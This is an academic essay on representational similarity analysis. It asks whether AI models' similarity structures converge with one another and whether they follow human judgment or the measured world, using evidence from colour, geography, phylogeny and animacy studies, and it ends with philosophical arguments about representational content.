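As evidence, Huh and colleagues reported that better language models agree more closely with image networks. One of their measures uses matched pairs of pictures and texts. For each pair, it finds the picture's ten nearest neighbours in the image network and the text's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, then computes the share that the two sets have in common. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is closer to RSA because it compares all the dot products at once, after subtracting the average vector from each model's vectors.

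Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for two reasons unrelated to convergence. The first is that scores can rise with width. If two networks assign unrelated random vectors of length *d* to *n* items, their expected CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*) rather than zero, so it is 0.5 when *d* and *n* are equal. The second is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could score high by chance.

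Their correction extends the shuffling test that Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe for RSA. They shuffled which text belongs to which picture, recomputed the scores for all pairs of layers, kept the best score, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold that 95 percent of these best scores fall below, and a real score counts only to the extent that it exceeds this threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and the real score is 0.60, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20.

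Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of an image network and a language model, using 1,024 pictures with texts from Wikipedia. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All dot products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | Whole arrangement of points | 0.89 | 0.39 |
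| Shared nearest neighbours | Which items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The trend in overall similarity mostly disappeared, but the trend in neighbours remained. The models placed the same items close together, but how close those items were differed between models. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim that remains, about neighbours only, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

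This fits the results of scoring image networks against people. Before any fitting, AligNet's students were good at spotting the one picture of a different kind, but bad at triplets that showed three different kinds. Any competent network may agree with people about close neighbours, while agreement about whether a dog is more like a tree or a car may depend on human data. Gröger and colleagues didn't test people, so this is only a suggestion. But their warning applies directly to comparisons with people, because RSA also uses all the distances, and researchers often report the best layer.

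### Replies from both sides

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger's comparison changes two things at once, because counting shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They devised a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all 1,024 items into a minimum spanning tree, the connected network with the smallest possible total length, and then counts how many of the 1,023 links the two models share.

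After Gröger's correction, all 204 combinations shared significantly more links than chance, and agreement generally grew with model size. You et al. conclude that relations converge globally as well as locally, and that exact distances converge much less. They also tried a stricter rule, which gave a shared link full credit only if the distances agreed and about 40 percent credit if they differed by a tenth. Scores fell to 39 percent of their former value for neighbours and 35 percent for the tree. A stricter rule was bound to lower the scores, but the trend with model size also flattened as the rule became stricter, which is more informative.

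The minimum spanning tree reflects global structure less than it might seem to, though. It always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. This helps explain why the tree scores and the neighbour scores correlated at 0.97 across the 204 combinations. A better test of global structure would count only the long links that connect distant clusters.

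Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose an account of what the models are converging on. In it, each object has a small set of attributes, every model has a direction for each attribute, and an object's vector is roughly a weighted sum of its attributes' directions, plus noise. The weights and the exact directions differ between models. A robin and a sparrow share so many attributes that they are close together in any good model, whereas the similarity between a robin and a hammer, which share almost none, depends mostly on the weights, the directions and the noise. This would explain why models agree better on neighbours than on overall distances.

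Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract attribute-like features from many models. These features often agreed better across models than the original vectors did. They also found that language models and other text models agree more about common words than rare ones. The pattern suggested that the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common has half the noise.

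Bangachev and colleagues treat the table of objects and attributes as the ground truth behind all the models. But it works just like the table in Saxe and colleagues' network, and the results from Bangachev and colleagues don't show whether the attributes come from the world or from people. There are more data for common words, and all of those data are sentences that people wrote.

Usama and Chang (2026) give the most sceptical reply in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that the models' internal states were more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.90) than on problems that most of them solved (0.83). If models converge because they represent reality correctly, their states should be more alike on the problems they solve, but this was true in only one of the four subjects, mathematics. In a control, models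 with random weights were also more alike (0.86) than trained models (0.61).

The control is important because random models contain no information about the world or human judgments, so their agreement must come from their similar designs, the problems they all received, or the measure. The measure could well be the source, because these are raw CKA scores from groups of about 200 problems and networks mostly thousands of units wide, and Gröger and colleagues found the most inflation under those conditions. That weakens the evidence for convergence on failed problems, along with any other claim of convergence that rests on raw CKA. The gap between failed and solved problems is harder to dismiss, since the two groups were of similar size and a count of shared neighbours gave the same result.

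### Taking away labels and language

The most direct way to separate the explanations is to train networks without human labels or text. SimCLR, which learned from ImageNet pictures alone, matches 47 percent of people's choices in THINGS, and DINOv2 did about as well as label-trained networks in later comparisons. Networks can therefore reach a raw match well above chance without labels or captions, though the effect of the training objective on scores suggests that labels and captions can raise it.

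Comparisons between vision and language also suggest that the agreement doesn't come mainly from labels. You and colleagues tested 204 combinations, and those involving image networks that never received a label or a caption also agreed significantly. These networks include DINOv2 and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Ramidi and Scharp also describe experiments in which Luo and colleagues compared image networks with word vectors learned from text. Networks trained without labels agreed with the word vectors better than networks trained with labels did. If the agreement came mainly from labels, the networks trained with labels should have agreed better.

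This is the best evidence so far that people and networks share some structure because both learn from the same world. Human choices still confound it, because people took the photographs. They photographed things that interested them, put those things in the middle of the frame, and took more pictures of dogs on sofas than of lichens on rocks. SimCLR was trained on ImageNet, whose pictures were found by searching for WordNet nouns. A network that learns from which things appear together in such pictures therefore learns partly from human choices, even if it is trained without words. Recordings that nobody framed, such as those from a camera mounted on a vehicle or an animal, would be a stricter test.

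Researchers could also keep the same pictures and change the labels. They could train one network on photographs labeled by biological family, a second on the same photographs labeled by habitat, and a third on the photographs without labels, then compare all three with people. In Saxe and colleagues' model, where the labels are the only information, they would completely determine the similarities. In real photographs, dolphins would still look like sharks even when grouped with cows, and the difference between the first two networks would show how much of the similarity structure came from the labels. The third network would show how much people and networks agree without labels.

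## Testing whether a network follows the world or human judgment where they differ

Changing a network's training can show why it agrees with people, but not whether the similarity structure they share is correct. To test that, researchers have to compare the network with something they have measured in the world. They need this comparison even if the network agrees well with people and people are right about most things, because the network's correlation with the world can still be much lower than one would expect.

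### How much a match with people guarantees

If a network's dissimilarity matrix correlates 0.7 with people's, and people's correlates 0.7 with the measured structure, the network's correlation with the measured structure can be as low as −0.02. A dissimilarity matrix can be written as a list of numbers, one for each pair of items. After subtracting the average, each list is a vector, and the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees, so the network can be as much as 91 degrees from the measured structure, and the cosine of 91 degrees is −0.02.

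The −0.02 also comes from the lower limit used for the toy network, where *a* is the network's correlation with people and *b* is people's correlation with the measurement:

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

Two correlations of 0.7 therefore don't guarantee that the third is positive, but two of 0.8 guarantee that it is at least 0.28, and two of 0.9 that it is at least 0.62. When *a* and *b* are positive, this minimum is above zero only if *a*² + *b*² is more than 1. The same formula holds for Spearman's coefficient, which is an ordinary correlation between ranks.

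These are worst cases, and most networks will do better, but many of the matches in this field are below 0.8.

### Adding ancestry to the four animals

Comparing a dolphin, a shark, a cow and a horse can show what a direct test adds. The cow is the dolphin's closest relative among the four. The horse belongs to a different branch of the mammals, and the shark is equally distant from all three. In the table, tied pairs share the average of their ranks.

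| Pair | Rank by ancestry | People's rank | Network's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| DH | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| CH | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| DS | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| SC | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| SH | 5 | 6 | 5 |

People's similarity judgments correlate with ancestry at 0.43 and the network's representations at 0.28, although the two correlate with each other at 0.89. Given only the 0.43 and the 0.89, the network's correlation with ancestry could have been anywhere from −0.04 to 0.80.

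Even 0.28 overstates the network's knowledge of ancestry, because the network is right only where people are also right. There are 11 ways to choose two rows of the table so that one pair is more closely related than the other. People get eight of these comparisons right, and the network gets seven of the same eight. People get the other three wrong, for example by putting the dolphin closer to the shark than to the cow, and the network makes the same three mistakes.

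A test of the world claim therefore has three steps:

1. Find a measure of the items that doesn't pass through anyone's judgment of similarity.
2. Choose items on which this measure and people disagree.
3. Score the network against both.

In the second step, if researchers pick the items with the largest disagreements, some of those disagreements will be due to chance because human judgments are noisy. Researchers can avoid this by using judgments from half of the participants to choose the items and judgments from the other half to score the network.

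### Shapes with a known arrangement

Cutzu and Edelman's animal-like solids satisfy the first step perfectly, because the experimenters set the shapes themselves. They chose parameters that placed the solids in regular patterns in the parameter space, such as a triangle or a square, and people's responses recovered these patterns almost exactly. The human and physical references are therefore nearly interchangeable for these shapes, so a network's score couldn't show which one it followed.

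*Similarity to reference shapes as a basis for shape representation* proposes that the visual system could preserve such an arrangement by representing each shape by its similarity to a number of reference shapes. A new animal might have a similarity of 0.8 to a cow, 0.6 to a horse and 0.1 to a shark. If a small change in the animal's shape changes these numbers only slightly, similar animals get similar numbers, and the representation preserves the arrangement of the shapes.

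The theory might also explain why people did worse with Cutzu and Edelman's star shapes, which don't look much like anything familiar. The stars would be the better test for a network, because people's judgments of them start to differ from the parameters.

### Colour, with the labels hidden

Human judgments can differ more from physical measurements when the stimuli are colours. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) used similarity ratings for pairs of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from web colour codes, as in the earlier study of six senses.

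RSA matches red in one matrix to red in the other by label. Kawakita and colleagues instead hid the labels and tested whether the distances alone could identify which colour was which. For the four animals, this would mean trying all 24 ways of pairing the network's animals with people's and keeping the pairing with the smallest total squared difference in rank. As in the shuffling test, swapping cow and horse fits as well as the correct pairing, so the distances identify only the dolphin and the shark.

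Nobody can try every pairing of 93 colours, so the researchers used a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. It works with a table Γ, whose entry Γ_ik is the probability that colour *i* in one matrix corresponds to colour *k* in the other, and looks for the table that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl,

where D and D′ are the two dissimilarity matrices and the sum runs over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so they ran it 500 times with different settings and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. Only then did they uncover the labels and count the colours that the method had paired with themselves. Guessing would get one colour in 93 right, or 1.08 percent.

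| Compared with typical viewers | Rank correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind viewers | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 scores only slightly higher than LAB, a standard formula for colour differences, on correlation, but far higher on matching rate. The matching rate is a harsh measure because it counts a colour paired with its closest neighbour as a complete miss, as in many of GPT-3.5's errors, and because a nearly symmetrical structure can flip and lose almost every match at once. A low rate shows that the fine detail differs, but it does not invalidate LAB's correlation of 0.71.

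The International Commission on Illumination built LAB from experiments in which people matched colours, and shaped it so that equal distances would look about equally different to a typical viewer. LAB therefore fails the first step of the test, and the LAB row can't show that GPT-4 follows people rather than physics. RGB is a little closer to a physical measure, since it records how much red, green and blue light a screen emits, but screens use three lights because human eyes have three kinds of cone. The RGB row does show that GPT-4 wasn't simply subtracting the numbers in the colour codes, which are RGB values.

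The comparison with colour-blind viewers is more informative. Both groups judged the same 93 colours, so the large difference between their matrices must come mainly from the viewers. GPT-4 matched 91.4 percent of colours with the typical group but only 1.08 percent with the colour-blind group, which is the rate expected from guessing. It follows the typical group where the two differ, presumably because people with typical vision wrote most of the text about colour. This is strong evidence that a network follows human judgment, provided that the claim specifies which humans, but no evidence that it follows the world.

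Later work has extended the comparison to networks that take in images. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, 2026) compared sixteen networks with human colour judgments, using both RSA and label-free matching. CLIP came closest to the fine structure of people's judgments.

Results from activations are less stable than those from GPT-4's answers. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that vectors for colour words in models trained only on text align with LAB, more closely in larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also found this alignment, but it peaks in the first few layers and falls by about 80 percent by the last one. Names that include a basic colour term keep more of the alignment than figurative names do. A researcher who looked only at the last layer would conclude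 that the model had hardly any colour structure. Both studies use LAB, so they too compare models with a summary of human vision.

### Light spectra

A physical reference for a surface's colour is its reflectance spectrum, the share of light it reflects at each wavelength. Similarity between spectra can differ completely from similarity as people judge it. For example, an eye might have a single kind of receptor, with sensitivities of 1, 2 and 1 to three wavelengths. A light with strengths of 2, 0 and 2 at those wavelengths would produce a response of 4, and so would a light with strengths of 0, 2 and 0. The two lights would look identical to this eye, although they have no wavelength in common. Human eyes have three kinds of cone, but they also confuse some physically different lights, called metamers.

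Metamers would be ideal items for the second step, but we can't use them to test a network whose input is ordinary photographs, because the camera has already reduced each spectrum to three numbers.

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, used measured spectra to train networks to recognise which of 1,600 surfaces covered an object in a computer-rendered scene, under 278 kinds of natural light. The networks did this well under new lights, and did better when the light changed along the range of natural daylight than when it changed across it. This result fits Shepard's suggestion about why human colour vision has three dimensions, though the training lights alone may explain it.

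The surfaces' spectra determined the correct answers, but the networks received the scenes as simulated human cone responses. If such a network matched people, it could be because both rely on human cone responses.

The more recent *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* tests a network that estimates the reflectance at each point of an image, using scenes from an earlier virtual-reality experiment with people. The network resembled people in most conditions. In the indoor scene, however, the colour immediately surrounding an object affected people's performance but had little effect on the network's, so the network followed the surface's reflectance more closely than people did. This isn't surprising, because the network was trained to estimate reflectance, but it shows that a network can resemble people in most conditions without sharing all their errors.

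### Evolutionary trees

Biologists infer evolutionary trees mainly from DNA and proteins, so the trees depend little on human similarity judgments. Researchers can compare a network with a tree by correlating their distances, as in the four-animal example, or by building a second tree from the network's distances. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) builds a tree from each model's distance matrix using neighbour joining, a standard algorithm, and scores it against the known tree. One score, quartet distance, compares how the two trees divide sets of four species.

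With four species, neighbour joining chooses the division into two pairs that minimises the sum of the distances within the pairs. In the toy network, pairing dolphin with shark and cow with horse gives 2.0 + 7.6 = 9.6. Pairing dolphin with cow and shark with horse gives 17.9, and the remaining division gives 18.6. The network's tree therefore joins the dolphin to the shark instead of the cow, its partner in the true tree. The network gets this quartet wrong even though it correlates positively with ancestry.

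Image networks seem to match the evolutionary tree mostly when they are given information about it. *Discovering Novel Biological Traits From Images Using Phylogeny-Guided Neural Networks* (2023) compared the distances between species in networks' embeddings with the species' evolutionary distances and physical differences. Only embeddings from networks given evolutionary information showed the clusters found in these two references.

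*Hierarchical Conditioning of Diffusion Models Using Tree-of-Life for Studying Species Evolution* (2024) ran a similar test on an image generator, using three ways of specifying which species to draw. The distances between species showed no agreement with evolution when each species had an arbitrary label. They showed some agreement with scientific names, since related species often share the first word of their names, and close agreement with codes based on each species' position in the evolutionary tree. Because those codes already contain the tree, citing the last result as evidence that the network discovered it would be circular, as would citing a match with human judgments that a network was fitted to produce.

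Networks that read DNA or proteins have the evidence for the tree in their input, which should give them a better chance of recovering it. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* finds that existing protein language models still consistently fail to recover evolutionary structure, even when they are good at filling in missing parts of a sequence. The paper's own model, Phyla, learned from more than 3,000 trees and beat the next-best model by 13 percent at reconstructing trees.

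The Arc Institute's Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of a genetic sequence by training on more than nine trillion letters of DNA and RNA. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) compares Evo 2's activations with the evolutionary tree for 2,458 species of bacteria. The researchers measured distance between species in three ways.

| Distance between species | Correlation with the tree |
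|---|---|
| Cosine distance between activation vectors | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through neighbouring species | 0.379 |
| Angle after a projection fitted to the tree | 0.504 |

For the second row, they linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and added up the steps along the shortest route between two species. This helps if the species lie on a curved surface, where the route along the surface is longer than a straight line. The third row uses a ten-dimensional projection that they fitted to the tree and scored on the same species, so 0.504 is probably too high. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first figure is a rank correlation and the other two are ordinary correlations.

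The researchers spent less than a week reproducing work by the company Goodfire, and their correlations are much weaker than Goodfire's. They suspect this is because of the species they chose. Both analyses found some evolutionary structure, but how much is still unsettled.

Such structure also doesn't show that Evo 2 has learned much about evolution, because related species tend to use similar short strings of DNA. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, counted how often each of the 4,096 possible six-letter strings occurs in a sequence. On 52 of 57 classification tasks, these counts did better than activations from a smaller version of Evo 2. None of the tasks involved evolutionary trees, and the counts could linearly predict only about 17 percent of the variation in a typical dimension of Evo 2's activations. String counts therefore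 may not explain the match with the tree, but they are the obvious baseline, and the reproduction doesn't include them.

Human classification may have influenced Evo 2 as well. One of its training datasets has tags inserted into the DNA that name the organism's domain, phylum and so on. The researchers kept these tags out of the sequences they tested, but they couldn't remove them from Evo 2's training.

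### Maps and mental maps

A place's coordinates don't depend on how similar people judge it to be to other places. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the probe explained 91 percent of the variance in the coordinates of places not used to fit it, but only 36 percent for places within New York City.

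Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the geography might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model represents only which country a place is in, the probe can learn a latitude and longitude for each country and put every French town in the middle of France. The probe would score well even though the model didn't represent latitude or longitude.

To check whether the model itself represents geography, the researchers left out one country at a time while fitting the probe. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predictions fell closer to the true location, so guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. So the model probably does represent some geography, though a feature for each continent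 or region could produce part of this result.

Most places are poor tests of whether a network follows the world or human judgment, because educated people know roughly where those places are. But people reliably get some places wrong. In 1978, the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people in San Diego to indicate the direction of Reno. Most pointed northeast, because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is northwest of San Diego.

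In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) asked three models 14 questions about the direction from one city to another, ten times each. In seven of the questions, the positions of the cities' states, countries or continents suggested a wrong answer.

| Model | Misleading questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33% | 86% |
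| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 86% |
| Llama-2 | 7% | 89% |

Models that follow human judgment where it differs from the map should show this pattern. GPT-4 printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still got the direction wrong. The cities in the misleading pairs also tend to lie almost due east or west of each other, which makes the question harder for anyone. That difficulty can't fully explain the errors, because all three models were always right about Lisbon and New York, whose latitudes are also only about two degrees apart.

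But the correct answer sometimes depends on how direction is measured. Fulman and colleagues count Toronto as southeast of Portland, Oregon, because it is further south. On a globe, however, the shortest route from Portland to Toronto starts out about 12 degrees north of east. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) scores directions along the shortest route, and in one of its examples the direction from a point at latitude 49 to a point at latitude 6 is northeast. By that rule, "northeast" is a better answer for Toronto than "southeast". San Diego and Reno are a safer test pair because they are close enough together that both rules give the same answer.

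Newer models can clearly do the calculation. In GPSBench, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 percent when asked for the direction between two pairs of coordinates. Matching coordinates to cities was much harder, and the best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right city only 23 percent of the time. Models often erred toward better-known places. For example, a model might take "Rye" to mean the English town when the question was about the one in Australia. Truong and colleagues didn't select cities that people tend to misplace, so their results don't show whether newer models still share people's mistake about Reno.

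### How a map gets into a language model

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* how text alone could produce the map that Gurnee and Tegmark found. They assume that how often two places appear together in text, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them. Values along the strongest axes of the word vectors must then change gradually across the map, for example from one coast to the other, so a linear probe can combine a few of these axes to recover latitude and longitude. They found the predicted pattern for the 48 contiguous US states in simple word vectors and in a large language model.

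The same reasoning puts the months on a circle, because December is as close to January as June is to July. The circle remained in word vectors even after the researchers removed all the data on how often months appear together. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, which provides enough information to recover the order of the months.

This route from the world to the network passes through human writing, so the vectors should follow the writing where it differs from the map. If people mention Reno with Las Vegas more often than the distance would suggest, the vectors should place Reno too close to Las Vegas, which is east of San Diego. The model would then have the same distortion as the people in Stevens and Coupe's experiment. Comparing the vectors for such cities with both the true map and people's mental maps would test this.

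A network can also learn a map without its representations closely reflecting distances on that map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines a model trained on random routes through Manhattan's street network. A probe could identify 99.6 percent of the intersections from the model's activations with at least 90 percent accuracy, and the activations also encoded which moves were possible from each intersection. But intersections that are close on the map had only slightly more similar features than distant ones. RSA against street distances would therefore give this model a poor score, even though it had learned the streets almost perfectly.

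*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) reports a similar result in tasks where models had to work out unstated relations. The models mainly stored links between pairs of things and combined them when needed, relying less on a single coordinate system. If GPT-4 works this way, it could have correct coordinates for both cities and still answer from the link between Canada and the United States.

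### When is a cow-shaped mug like a cow?

Each test so far has compared people with a single measured structure. *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used pictures that have at least two such structures. The pictures formed nine sets of three, each with an animal, an ordinary object, and an object shaped like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug.

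One reference matrix groups the pictures by whether they show a living animal, which puts the cow mug with the mug, while the other groups them by whether they show something that looks like an animal, which puts it with the cow. The matrices disagree on 162 of the 351 pairs that the 27 pictures make, so they correlate at only 0.07. The researchers compared both matrices with people's arrangements of the pictures on a screen and with the last layers of two networks trained on ImageNet.

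| | Living animal or not | Looks like an animal or not |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

People distinguished animals from objects and also things that look like animals from things that don't, but the networks made only the first distinction. VGG-19 matched the difference between animals and objects better than people did. A researcher could report that the network follows the world where appearances sway human judgment, or that it misses an obvious likeness that people see. Both reports would fit the results, because a cow mug is not alive but is shaped like a cow. The claim that the network mirrors the world therefore has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies which of these relations it refers to.

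Whether an object looks like an animal also depends on the observer. When Bracci and colleagues compared the pictures pixel by pixel, the animal-shaped objects resembled their ordinary counterparts but were not especially similar to the matching animals. The cow mug resembles the cow in features such as eyes and limbs, which matter a great deal to people. A researcher who wanted a reference free of human judgment would have to measure shape in some other way, and different measures could again disagree.

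Activity in people's higher visual areas followed appearance more than animacy, even while they were reporting whether each picture showed a living animal. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) measured the timing of brain responses with scalp electrodes. The first responses to animal lookalikes closely resembled responses to animals, and weaker signals of what the objects really were came later.

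Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, tried to make networks group the lookalikes with animals. Their standard AlexNet correlated at 0.60 with the matrix that groups lookalikes with objects and at 0.07 with the matrix that groups them with animals. After further training in which lookalikes were labelled as animals, the figures were 0.16 and 0.57. They also tried training on faces and bodies, training that favoured shape over texture, adding feedback connections, and using a network informed by language, but only the changed labels had this effect. Both groupings are true of the objects, and the network followed the one that its training labels rewarded.

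## What a match can show about content

A standard AlexNet groups a cow-shaped mug with other mugs, and an AlexNet trained on different labels groups it with cows. Whether either network has made a mistake depends on what its states are about. The same is true of any claim that a network represents dogs, colours or kinship. Researchers who base such a claim on a high score against human judgments need an argument along these lines:

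1. The network's similarity structure matches that of people's judgments.
2. People's judgments express their mental representations of things such as dogs and colours.
3. Those mental representations represent the world.
4. Therefore, the network represents the world.

RSA tests only whether the network matches people's judgments. The result can vary with the layer, task or set of items, but researchers know how to check for a match.

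People's similarity judgments presumably express their mental representations, but they also depend on how people do the task. Someone who silently names three photographs and compares the names may choose a different odd one out from someone who compares the pictures, even if both represent the objects in the same way. People's judgments also differ from activity in their visual cortex, so a network that matches the judgments hasn't matched everything that goes on in people's heads.

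The claim that people's states represent the world can mean that the states are about the world or that they are right about it. People who believed whales were fish were wrong, but their belief was still about whales. Quine and Shepard's evolutionary argument gives some reason to think people are right about relations that affected their ancestors' survival. But people can be right or wrong about whales only if they have thoughts about whales, and a theory of content has to explain how they can have such thoughts.

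Even if the first three statements are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because one thing doesn't acquire another's content by resembling it. A photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, but it is a photograph of the twin who stood in front of the camera. Resemblance isn't always transitive, either. Fodor and Lepore (1999) point out in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that leopards are like cats because both are felines, and like explosions because both are dangerous, but this doesn't make cats like explosions. Similarly, if we know only how well people match a network and how well they match the world, the correlation between the network and the world could fall anywhere in a wide range.

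### The circle

A matrix of human similarity judgments is a table of numbers. It counts as a table about dogs and colours because we already assume that the people who produced it were thinking about dogs and colours. So if we use a network's similarity to the human matrix to explain why its states are about dogs, we are relying on human states that are already about dogs. Explaining those human states in the same way would require another system to compare people with.

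Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, makes a similar point about brain scans. When a brain region's similarity structure matches another structure, the match is evidence of what the region represents, but the content is "derivative on the content ascribed to that structure". RSA can transfer an interpretation from one matrix to another only after someone has interpreted the first.

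Whether this is a problem depends on the researcher's aim. A French–English dictionary helps an English speaker learn what "chien" means, although it can't explain how any word comes to have a meaning. Similarly, a human reference might help a researcher guess the content of a network's states if there is independent reason to think they have any, but it can't explain why they have it. The difficulty arises even for a network that has never learned from human data, so it differs from the circularity of fitting a network to human judgments and then citing its agreement with them.

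### From position to meaning

Philosophers argued about what a match can show about content before RSA was named. In *Neurosemantics*, Paul Churchland (2009) describes the general problem as matching one person's concepts with another's in a way that preserves their meaning. In the late 1980s, he had proposed that meaning depends on position in an activation space, so that states that lie close together have similar contents. In one of his illustrations, each face has a position in a three-dimensional space, though he thought people's real face space probably had at least twenty dimensions.

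Some evidence favours the proposal, which would explain why people largely agree about similarity and why they recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. But Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that two people's concepts can have similar positions in a space only if both people share that space. For that, the dimensions must have the same meaning for both, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. For example, nearby faces in the face space will look alike if one dimension stands for the width of the nose, but they may not if it stands for the weight of the face's owner.

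Churchland could reply that a dimension gets its meaning from its causes, so the red dimension is about red because red things activate it. Fodor and Lepore ask why the concept of a dog shouldn't get its meaning from dogs in the same way. If it does, position in the space no longer helps explain what the concept is about.

### Colour networks with different inputs

In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell tried to meet the objection by comparing only distances. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own space. This comparison doesn't require deciding whether the dimensions of the two spaces mean the same thing, or even whether the spaces have the same number of dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller version of the work in 2000.

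The researchers trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in several ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. Three of the codes used instrument readings of light at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. One represented 12 readings as decimal numbers, another represented them as binary digits, and a third spread each reading over five units. A fourth code used only the sample's number in the list.

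The first experiment measured the distances between each network's hidden-layer activations for all pairs of samples, then correlated these distances across networks. A second experiment varied the number of hidden units, and networks with only one or two failed to learn the task.

| Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Decimal, binary and spread-out readings | above 0.8 |
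| Decimal readings, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| List numbers, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Decimal readings against list numbers, second experiment | about 0.3 |

Laakso and Cottrell conclude that individuals with different sensory systems can represent the world in similar ways. But the codes that led to high agreement were themselves similar. Distances between the samples in the decimal code correlated at nearly 1 with those in the spread-out code and at about 0.6 with those in the binary code. Only the list numbers were really different, and in the second experiment the networks that used them agreed weakly with the others. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training is the most likely reason. Even the list numbers carried some information about colour, because the list was sorted by it.

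The five labels could also account for much of the agreement. In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units, so its activations lie in a cube. Suppose a network puts all samples of each colour in one corner, with a different corner for each colour. About a fifth of all pairs of samples share a colour, so the distance between them is zero. If two such networks assigned colours to corners at random, their distances would still correlate at about 0.8, because both separate the same groups. Real networks won't collapse the groups so completely, but a correlation just above 0.8 is weak evidence that they match in whether they place red closer to purple or to green.

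Networks that learn the same task can develop different similarity structures. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to a wider range of small networks. The networks that sorted colours developed consistent structures that matched human colour judgments, but those that sorted faces could differ from one another, and their structures sometimes reflected artificial relations rather than what people would call facial likeness.

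### What either network is about

Laakso and Cottrell found a way to compare systems whose units don't correspond, and Churchland called it a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, notes that RSA works in nearly the same way, and that the 2008 paper that introduced RSA to neuroscience cites Laakso and Cottrell's work as an inspiration.

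Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In a neural space, each dimension is the activity of a neuron or unit. In a semantic space, each dimension is a property, such as the width of a nose. The correlations compare neural spaces. To conclude that the contents also match, someone has to show that states in corresponding positions have corresponding contents, and the correlations don't show this.

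The supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* gives an example to illustrate the paper's argument. One person represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another represents it as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people represent it very differently. Dujmović and colleagues created an actual case of this with their single-pixel networks.

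The four animals from the toy network show that matching distances are not enough to determine what a network represents. Four villages could have the same coordinates on a map, in kilometres, as the animals have in the network's activation space. The network's dissimilarity matrix would then correlate perfectly with the distances between the villages, but it correlates at only 0.89 with people's judgments of the animals. If the better match determined the content, the network would represent villages it has never had contact with.

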